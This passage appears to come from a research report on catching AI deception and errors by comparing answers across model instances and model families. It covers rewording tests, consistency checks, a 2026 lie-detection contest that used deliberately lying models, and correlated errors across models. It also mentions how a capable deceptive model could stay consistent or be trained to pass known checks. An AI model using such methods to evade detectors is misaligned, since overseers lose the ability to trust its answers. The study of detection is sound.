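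The reverse inference, from agreement to truth, is much weaker, though people often make it. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output, treats low semantic entropy as a sign of "factual grounding". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* likewise describes consistent answers as more trustworthy and suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate for hospitals. Such a gate would stop some guesses, but a model that had learned an outdated dose could give the same wrong dose ten times and pass.

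Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from a family of small models called Qwen3. After a model had invented one claim, it was more likely to invent the next, because it was continuing a text that contained the first. Later inventions can also look more settled. Their semantic entropy was about 30% lower than that of the first invention, though there were nearly four times as many of them. This is a practical reason to put a question to a fresh instance instead of asking a follow-up in the same conversation, where the model would still be building on its earlier mistake.

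### Rewording the question

Repeating a question word for word cannot reveal whether the answer depends on the phrasing. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested rewording as part of a broader method for evaluating models whose decisions no human can verify. They had GPT-4 reword each of 104 questions about future events three times. One question asked whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports would fall below 50% by 2035, and a reworded version asked whether its contribution would drop under 50% before then.

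When asked about the same event in different words, GPT-4 gave forecasts that differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases, and the older GPT-3.5 did so in 30.8%. The researchers also asked the identical question four times to measure how much of this was random. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the large differences, so wording must have caused most of them.

The result also depends on which words the auditor changes. In tests of a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation, rewording a random fact seldom changed the verdict, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts. The researchers needed access to the model's internal workings to identify that fact, and an official using a commercial chatbot would not have that access.

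Rewording a question works best at exposing lies triggered by a particular phrase. If a model misleads people whenever they mention a certain company by name, describing the company without naming it might get a true answer. But a model that recognises the company from the description will give the same false answer.

### Asking linked questions

Fluri and colleagues call their general method a consistency check. The auditor checks a model's answers against a rule that true answers must satisfy, which can reveal an error even if the auditor doesn't know the correct answers. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup. It must then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, since a team has to do that to win the tournament. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the auditor can't tell which.

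In general, the auditor finds a relation P among some questions that guarantees a relation Q among their true answers. If the questions satisfy P and the model's answers break Q, the model has made a mistake. Rewording is the simplest case, with P meaning "these questions ask the same thing" and Q meaning "these answers match". The researchers tested three other rules on forecasts, scoring each violation from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of tests in which the score exceeded 0.2:

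| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Some forecasts can only move one way over time (the 100-metre world record cannot get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the first two rules but only a little better on the third. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks may keep finding mistakes as models improve. Those models are now old, but the researchers also found contradictions in a system far better than any human at its task. They gave the chess engine Leela Chess Zero pairs of equivalent positions, such as a board without pawns and its mirror image. Its estimates of a player's winning chances were nearly always similar for both positions, but in rare cases they differed by as much as 69 percentage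 points. A beginner could see that one of the estimates must be wrong. A deliberate search for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as a random search.

A model can contradict itself without lying. GPT-3.5 once denied a suspect bail, then granted it when researchers made the suspect's record worse, and it did something similar in 78 of 1,560 cases. Presumably it was just bad at the task. A contradiction proves that the model made an error, but it suggests deception only if lying instances contradict themselves more often than honest ones do.

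Fluri and colleagues assume that questioning separate instances can expose a lie, because consistency is easier for someone telling the truth. This is plausible because a false claim usually conflicts with many true ones, and a liar has to change those too. An adviser that wants to hide a company's bankruptcy may also have to lie about its staff, its debts and the court that handled the case. The more questions two instances have to answer, the more likely they are to invent different details.

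Those chances add up over several questions. Suppose honest instances agree on each detail 98% of the time and deceptive ones 80% of the time. One agreement lowers a 20% suspicion of deception only to about 17%. Five in a row lower it to 8%, and twenty lower it to less than 1%, provided that each question gives a deceptive instance a genuinely new chance to slip. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, lists a more flexible version called cross-examination, in which one model questions another over several turns. The questioner can follow up on gaps in the last answer, so answers are harder to rehearse than with a fixed list of questions.

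However, a capable model could work out the truth, change one fact and answer every other question as if the change were true. Some lies also have few connections to anything the auditor could ask about. For example, a made-up side effect of a new drug contradicts little except the trial data. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) also point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite has not contradicted itself.

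Fluri and colleagues therefore warn that a model can pass every check and still be wrong. They also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Large violations of the first rule in the table fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the model became slightly less consistent when they reworded questions. If training has the same effect, a developer could teach a model to pass the familiar checks without making it much more reliable on others. The auditor would therefore benefit from keeping some checks secret.

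### Telling the instances different things

An anonymous online puzzle, *If I have multiple identical AI Oracles that can answer only Yes*, describes an owner who keeps a superhuman oracle on an isolated computer and lets it answer only "yes", "no" or "unknown". The owner expects it to start lying to get out, and considers running identical copies and giving one copy information the others lack. This information would be chosen so that it distorts the answers only if the oracle is trying to trick the owner.

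The owner first considers letting one copy believe it is alone and telling another that there are two of them, but immediately realizes that the second copy would guess the plan and answer as if it didn't know about the other.

A more promising approach is to vary information that bears on the model's possible motive but doesn't change the right answer. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends one of two funds, as in the Bayreuth experiment. An auditor could tell one instance that the bank earns more from the first fund and another that it earns more from the second, while quoting both instances the same fees. If the customer's question doesn't concern the bank's profit, an honest adviser should recommend the same fund each time, and one that favours the bank would switch. Asking with the opposite slant to detect flattery is the same kind of test.

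But the auditor has to guess the motive correctly. A chatbot that favoured the first fund for some other reason would recommend it in both conversations. A capable model might also disbelieve the auditor, particularly if the auditor often makes things up. Honest answers should sometimes change with the background too, since a surgeon and a worried patient asking about the same operation need different replies.

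Giving instances different factual information also helps, mainly in telling honest mistakes from lies. For example, a model whose training data predates a coup may call the country stable. If one instance stops saying this when the auditor gives it a recent news report, the others were probably just out of date. If an instance still says it after being given the report, the auditor has more reason to worry, though the instance may have misread the report.

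### How often do honest instances disagree?

All four methods produce false alarms when honest instances disagree. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably current models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variations change the wording, objects or layout.

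The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires a model to get all four prompts in a family right across repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score. They scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures came from inconsistency, not a lack of ability. The strict score ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

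If two honest instances are each right 97% of the time, they can disagree on at most 6% of questions, far below the 19% in the official's calculation. With m still at 10%, a disagreement would then raise a suspicion of 20% to about 79%. But 20% is a high prior suspicion. Suppose instead that the model is deceptive on one question in a thousand, and an agency puts each of 10,000 questions to two instances. Comparison would flag about nine of the ten deceptive cases, along with up to 600 honest disagreements, so an investigator might find only one lie in every 68 flags.

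Long interrogations make this worse. If honest instances agree on each detail 98% of the time, as in the earlier example, about a third of honest pairs would disagree at least once in twenty questions. A rule that treated any contradiction as proof of deception would wrongly label many honest advisers as deceptive.

Although these alarms don't indicate deception, they do show that at least one of the two answers is wrong, which an official would usually want to know. Running the model a few more times may also show whether the mismatch was a one-off error. Other false alarms come from errors in the comparison itself. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, and the program counted these as different meanings.

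The exam's figures don't transfer directly to advisers. Kelly and colleagues kept only original questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, so the figures may overstate how often models slip on easy questions. But people also ask advisers much harder questions. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and 316 of the 544 prompts included an image (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Extra reasoning time helped much less with those mistakes than with mistakes on text. An auditor should therefore measure how often honest instances disagree on each kind of question before treating a mismatch as evidence of a lie.

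### A contest in catching lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need models that lie on known occasions. In the summer of 2026, the research group Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing project at Northeastern University, ran a contest with such models. The announcement, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. The organisers asked a model about a topic several times without any pressure to lie, and if it gave the same answer each time, they took that as its belief. They counted a later statement that contradicted this belief as a lie.

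Nineteen teams submitted detectors, which scored how likely each conversation with a model was to contain a lie. The models came from three families and included versions that the organisers had trained to lie in different styles. One version of Gemma, for example, said that Somalia was a delicious type of pasta.

In the outside-only track, a detector could read the conversation, put further questions to the suspect model and consult a smaller, trusted model as a judge. In the internal-access track, it could also examine the suspect's internal activity. No detector could use the internet. EleutherAI, a research group whose team led for most of the month, published its results on the contest's two practice datasets, Iris and Notus. The scores below are AUROC, averaged across the three model families:

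| Detector | Access | Iris | Notus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' basic judge | Outside only | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Organisers' best internal detector | Internal | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| EleutherAI | Outside only | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| EleutherAI | Internal | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On the last day, SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.95 without internal access and 0.97 with it. These scores were on the practice data, and the organisers reserved hidden test data for the final ranking. The basic judge had nearly solved Iris before the contest began, so Notus is the better guide to how much the teams added.

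EleutherAI's outside-only detector works in two stages. First, the judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrites that reply as a plain list of factual claims. Second, it judges twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite order to cancel any preference for the first one listed. SAIN used elaborate instructions and a specially trained model that needed only a single pass.

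EleutherAI's detector is largely a fact-checker. Its judge is instructed to mark a reply as deceptive if even one confident claim is false, so an honest mistake would count as a lie. This worked because most of the lies concerned facts that the judge knew. EleutherAI doubts that a judge weaker than the model it is judging could do the same for new research or matters of judgement, which is where people most need protection from a superhuman adviser.

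In a separate experiment, the team tested how a judge can detect a lie when the reply contains no clues. They chose 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had answered wrongly every time. They gave all 120 the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer, which was a lie only for the first 60. Judges from three model families still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether a judge could answer the question correctly did better, at about 0.82. The judge's own ability to answer served as a rough guide to whether the Gemma model could, which is possible because models are trained on much of the same text.

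Access to a model's internal activity helped less than one might expect. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula fit to a model's activity during known lies and honest answers. EleutherAI tested five probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets but gave lies lower scores than honest answers on at least one other. The team's final internal-access detector therefore used a probe only in conversations where the model had used software tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check. It relied mainly on the outside-only method and on showing the suspect model its own conversation and asking whether the final reply was honest.

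The contest's definition of a lie also differs from deception. It includes a false answer that a model has announced will be false for the sake of an exercise, though that would mislead nobody. It leaves out misleading by omission without stating anything false, a kind of deception that EleutherAI considers increasingly important as models take on longer tasks.

EleutherAI found that Qwen 3.5 27B was highly effective at recognising lies in its own conversations when they were presented as another model's. The approach did not transfer to Gemma or Nemotron, the other two model families in the contest.

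## How independent are the answers of different models?

Separate runs of one model repeat its consistent mistakes, so someone who wants an independent second opinion might ask a model from another company. Companies train their models separately and on partly different data, so the models might make different mistakes. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of models, and the results are mostly discouraging.

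The researchers asked ordinary questions, gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, and counted the wrong answers, so their tests measure honest error rather than deception. Models that lie might agree more or less often than these results suggest, because models with a shared motive can give matching answers without making the same mistake.

### The jury theorem

The case for asking several advisers goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and the jurors' errors are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. If each juror is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of twenty-five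 98%.

Without independence, the gain can disappear. If all twenty-five jurors make the same mistakes, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single juror. The theorem also implies that adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, perhaps because they have all read the same false story.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of questions the vote failed even though some model was right.

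### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is how many fully independent opinions a panel is worth. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The value of φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If two models each err on a third of questions and φ is 0.391, then when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 59% of the time, instead of the 33% expected if their errors were unrelated.

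The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent votes cuts the variance to 1/k of a single vote's. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, averaging cuts the variance only to (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k of a single vote's. Setting that fraction equal to 1/n and solving for n gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

Nine models with φ at 0.391 are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five such models are worth 1.95, so the last four add only about 0.23. As the panel grows, the total approaches but never exceeds 1/φ, or about 2.6. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove a related result in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. If every pair of models is equally correlated, the chance of a wrong verdict can level off above zero as more models are added.

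### Nine models worth two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as the right answer.

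Kohli also worked out how well independent voters would have done. He recorded how often each model confused one label with another, separately for questions that people found easy, middling and hard, and then simulated votes drawn independently at those rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, but the real one only 72.0%. He repeated the test on two more sets of sentences and on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two chatbot replies:

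| Questions | Best single model | Panel of nine | Predicted for independent voters | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel was still of some use to someone without an answer key, who can't tell which model is best. On the first set, the average member was right about 68% of the time, so the vote beat a model chosen at random by about four percentage points.

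Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 questions in the first set, and they were right on 90.9% of them. If the models had been equally accurate but independent, their unanimous answers would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. No comparison among the nine models would have flagged the 29 unanimous answers that were wrong.

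Some questions are hard for every model, which would make errors coincide even if the models had nothing else in common. Kohli estimates that difficulty explains only about 7% of the gap on the first set, or 13.5% if difficulty is divided more finely. However, he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so shared errors on questions that people find easy but every model finds hard would still count as unexplained correlation.

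Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, and 36 of these came from the third of questions on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

For people, Kohli puts the effective number at 4.0 to 5.8, about twice the figure for models. This comparison is probably biased in people's favor. Kohli had no panels of actual people, so he simulated them by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred on each question, which erases any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The same hundred people had also set the answer key.

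Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used the same three sources of sentences with 32 models. On questions with one right answer, the panel was still worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes. The 32 models did about as well as two to four randomly chosen people at estimating how people divide on a question, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. A third measure, of how varied the models' deviations from human opinion were, gave an effective number of 4.2 to 6.5. The effective number therefore depends on what the panel is used for.

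An average over pairs can also hide cases where every model is wrong, and in those cases no way of voting or choosing among their answers can recover the right one. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models and found some open-ended problems in mathematics and code that every model got wrong. Predictions based on pairs of models put the rate of such failures 2.5 to 8.3 times too low. On multiple-choice questions, including science questions, at least one model was nearly always right. But when Chen removed the options from the science questions, there were some that no model answered correctly, and people seldom give an adviser a list of options.

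### More capable models err more alike

Kohli's correlation measures whether two models fail on the same question. For someone comparing answers, it matters more whether they give the same wrong answer, because two different answers would show that at least one model is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by counting how often two models' answers matched on questions both got wrong.

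Researchers used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On Stanford's HELM, which had 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On a leaderboard from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, random errors would match 12.7% of the time, and the real figure was 42.3%. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

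Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, being from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and design mattered more than on HELM, and accuracy mattered less.

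Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

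Suppose that two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and they would happen to choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

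The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern. Where the key is wrong, good models all give the same correct answer and are marked wrong. These questions make up a larger share of a model's errors as it makes fewer real mistakes. Two later studies suggest that faulty keys are not the main explanation for shared error in general, although neither checked these leaderboards. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates, one from each of 30 models, would be worth only 1.65 independent ones. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. Gorbett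 and colleagues found strong correlations even on a carefully checked set of simple statements.

The models on the two leaderboards are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes a small exploratory check of newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, which found that confident errors still recurred across developers more often than expected by chance.

Shared errors matter any time one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model to be right 67% of the time, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

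### Forecasts, and the people who read them

Most of these tests used questions whose answers someone already knew. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested predictions instead. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had since been settled. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models together are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, and Kish's formula gives 1.2.

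The correlation of 0.77 overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models in a pair, so their errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of all questions resolve as yes, and that two forecasters pick probabilities at random, unrelated to each other or to the outcome, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. Part of the correlation between the models' errors therefore comes from the unpredictability of events. All three models also overestimate the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

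Spiro also tested whether such biases had spread to human forecasters. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and measured how the human consensus on each had moved. The consensus moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but it also moved towards the truth as people learned more. Once Spiro allowed for that, he found no significant effect from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed, so the result doesn't rule one out. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

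In an earlier set of forecasts, made before ChatGPT, people already erred in much the same pattern as the models, overestimating most on questions about technology. Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from what people had written. Five categories of question provide only limited evidence, but the result suggests that when people ask an AI adviser to check their judgement, it may agree because it learned the same mistake from the same sources.

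### How often two models accept the same false claim

False agreement is the case in which two models both accept the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often it happens from three quantities. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and ρ the correlation between those errors. Then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two equally accurate models, the formula gives:

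| Error rate of each model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 5% |

If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, the second accepts 10% of the false claims that the first accepts, and its disagreement exposes the other 90%. If the correlation is 0.4, the second accepts 46%. In the formula for harm, this percentage is the chance that no check flags a bad answer.

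The accuracy of two advisers can matter more than how independent their errors are. If each has an error rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the rate of false agreement is 4.6%. Halving the correlation lowers it to 2.8%, while halving both error rates lowers it to 2.2%. A second adviser that differs more from the first but makes many more mistakes may therefore be a worse check than a similar one that is more accurate.

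To apply the formula, an auditor needs to know which claims are false. Its ρ describes honest errors, so two deceptive models might still agree even if ρ is low.

### Claims and their opposites

Gorbett and colleagues looked for a way to measure false agreement without an answer key. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and had it judge the two claims separately.

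The test checks the consistency of two models at once, using a pair of claims that can't both be true. If both models accept both claims, an auditor can be certain that they have accepted the same false claim, without knowing which one is false. The researchers call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

The real rate of shared error can be much higher than this floor. If "smaller" is true, two models might both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", making the same error without contradicting themselves. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those 10 pairs, the floor is 6%, while the real rate is 10%. The other four errors look the same as agreement on the truth.

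No analysis of the same answers alone can find those four errors. If an auditor swapped which claim in a pair was true, the models' answers would stay the same, but a shared error would become a shared correct answer. To learn more from the answers, the auditor would have to assume something about which claims are true.

The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends on the model. At first, it was 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models tended to answer yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, it was 30% to 78%. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false, but only 2% to 11% could be proven false using the floor. The check works worst on the models that seem most reliable, because a model trained to answer complementary claims consistently would have a floor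 near zero, however many errors it shared with others.

The researchers also read the models' internal activity, using probes fitted to known true and false claims. After the same correction, the models' outputs falsely agreed on 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the outputs.

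Pairing models from different families helped very little. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an auditor would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

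Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both models had accepted. It scored an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets, depending on the probe. In some cases it did worse than guessing, which would send a reviewer to the wrong claims. A simpler score, based on how confident the probes were, needed no examples of false agreement and reached 0.71 to 0.77. Combining two models' activity gave no improvement over using the better model's alone. A more accurate probe, trained only to separate true claims from false ones, scored highest, at 0.90.

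In these tests, models gave yes-or-no verdicts on fixed claims, with any step-by-step reasoning switched off. Models judging each other's longer answers might share more or fewer errors.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious reason different models' answers are not independent is that developers train them on much of the same public text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text contains many factual errors, which models can reproduce. Later training removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but developers are less likely to notice and correct obscure ones.

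*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models from rival developers on the features of different writing systems, collecting 12,000 answers in all. The models tended to make the same kinds of mistake about the same features, and the paper concludes that the bias comes from the text they all learned from. The result makes a quirk of one company's model an unlikely explanation. But rival companies also use similar training methods, and the result doesn't rule those out as the cause.

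Some evidence suggests that training methods affect how similar models' mistakes are. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models that had been through instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches them to follow requests. Spiro suggests that training on human approval may push models towards similar habits. A model's basic design may matter less than one would expect. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that switching from the transformer, the design used by nearly all current models, to an alternative called Mamba may not make errors much more diverse. They also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

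To separate these causes, researchers would need models trained by the same method on different text, and others trained by different methods on the same text, but leaderboards include few such pairs.

### Making errors less alike

Simple attempts to make the models' answers more independent have mostly failed. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the options and made the models' choices more random, but the nine models were still worth about 2.2 independent votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the models and independent voters, except for one unstable method that helped on some questions and hurt on others.

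Choosing the panel more carefully helps a little. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members. The best swaps replaced top models that duplicated one another with weaker models, ranked 15th to 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and the panel's opinions became more varied. The researchers needed an answer key to find these swaps, so the method suits someone who can first test the models on similar questions with known answers.

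In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to get less correlated answers from a single model. They worked with formal specifications, which state in precise logic what a program must do. One task asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Of the 30 specifications Qwen3.6-Flash wrote, eight contained the same mistake, allowing −1 even when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen a wrong specification.

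Their method cuts the model's first attempts into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express every first attempt, but a program chooses the cuts so that the same specification has a different structure in each. The model then writes the specification again in each language without seeing the other version. The method accepts an answer only if an automated solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. Since the model can't reuse one structure in both languages, it is less likely to make the same mistake in both.

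This made the errors somewhat less alike. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share with the same meaning fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of programming tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on a harder set. The specifications that passed were also more often correct. With GPT-5.4 mini on the harder set, about 50% were correct, compared with 28% under voting. When the researchers built the two languages from separate halves of the first attempts, without controlling their structure, the share of correct specifications was about 15% lower, so using two arbitrary languages is not enough.

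However, the method often gives no answer. It accepted a specification on only 9% of the harder tasks, compared with 49% for voting. Withholding an answer was mostly justified, because the first attempts included a correct specification on only 13% of those tasks. Even so, between a third and a half of the specifications it accepted on the harder set failed the researchers' tests. Most of these wrong acceptances came from tasks where every first attempt was wrong, so both languages were built from faulty pieces. The method also needs answers that a solver can compare exactly, which rules out questions such as whether a country is safe for returning dissidents.

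Both approaches compare models only with each other. Zietsman (2026) argues that a reviewer also needs an outside statement of what is correct, and illustrates this with a small test in which four AI reviewers each checked five short programs five times. Each program had a planted bug that broke a rule from a specialist field. One program swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, and the other three missed it every time. Claude stated that the swapped times were the official ones. Another program broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis, and the reviewers missed it in all 20 attempts.

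Zietsman chose the bugs to test his argument, and two of the four reviewers were built on Anthropic models, so we can learn little from the results about how often this happens. But the two cases need different remedies, since a second model family was enough to catch the fuel mistake, while someone had to consult the published rules to catch the coding mistake.

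## Can comparing answers make honesty the best policy for a model?

Besides using comparison to catch mistakes, a developer could build it into training by rewarding a model according to how its answers relate to those of other models. With the right reward, a model would do best by reporting what it believes, even on questions nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried this with language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They used peer prediction, which economists developed for online reviews and which scores an answer by how much it helps predict other respondents' answers.

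### Paying for honest reviews

A website that pays people to review products can't pay them for accuracy, because nobody can look up a product's true quality. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why paying them for agreeing with each other also fails. Suppose half of all products are good and please 85% of buyers, while the other half are poor and please 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should suspect that the product is poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being pleased. A reviewer paid for agreement would therefore report a good experience instead.

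Their solution, published in 2005, is to pay for prediction instead. The website turns each review into a forecast of what another reviewer will say. A bad review becomes a 54% chance that the other review is good, and a good review becomes a 71% chance. The reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to what the other reviewer actually said. The disappointed buyer now expects to score −0.69 by being honest and −0.75 by lying. The website does the calculations, so reviewers only have to say what happened to them.

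Under this rule, honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer can gain by lying if all the others are honest. But the website has to know in advance how common good products are and how often good and bad products please people.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, removes that requirement. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

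A puzzle in Qiu and colleagues' slides shows why this can favour the truth. A circle of radius 1 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 3 until it is back where it started. It turns four times, because going around the larger circle adds a turn, but most people say three. People who know the right answer often also know the tempting mistake, while those who make the mistake seldom see the alternative. Suppose 30% of a group say four and expect a quarter of the others to agree, while the other 70% say three and expect only 5% to say four. The average prediction for "four" is then 11%, below the actual 30%, so "four" wins despite being the minority answer.

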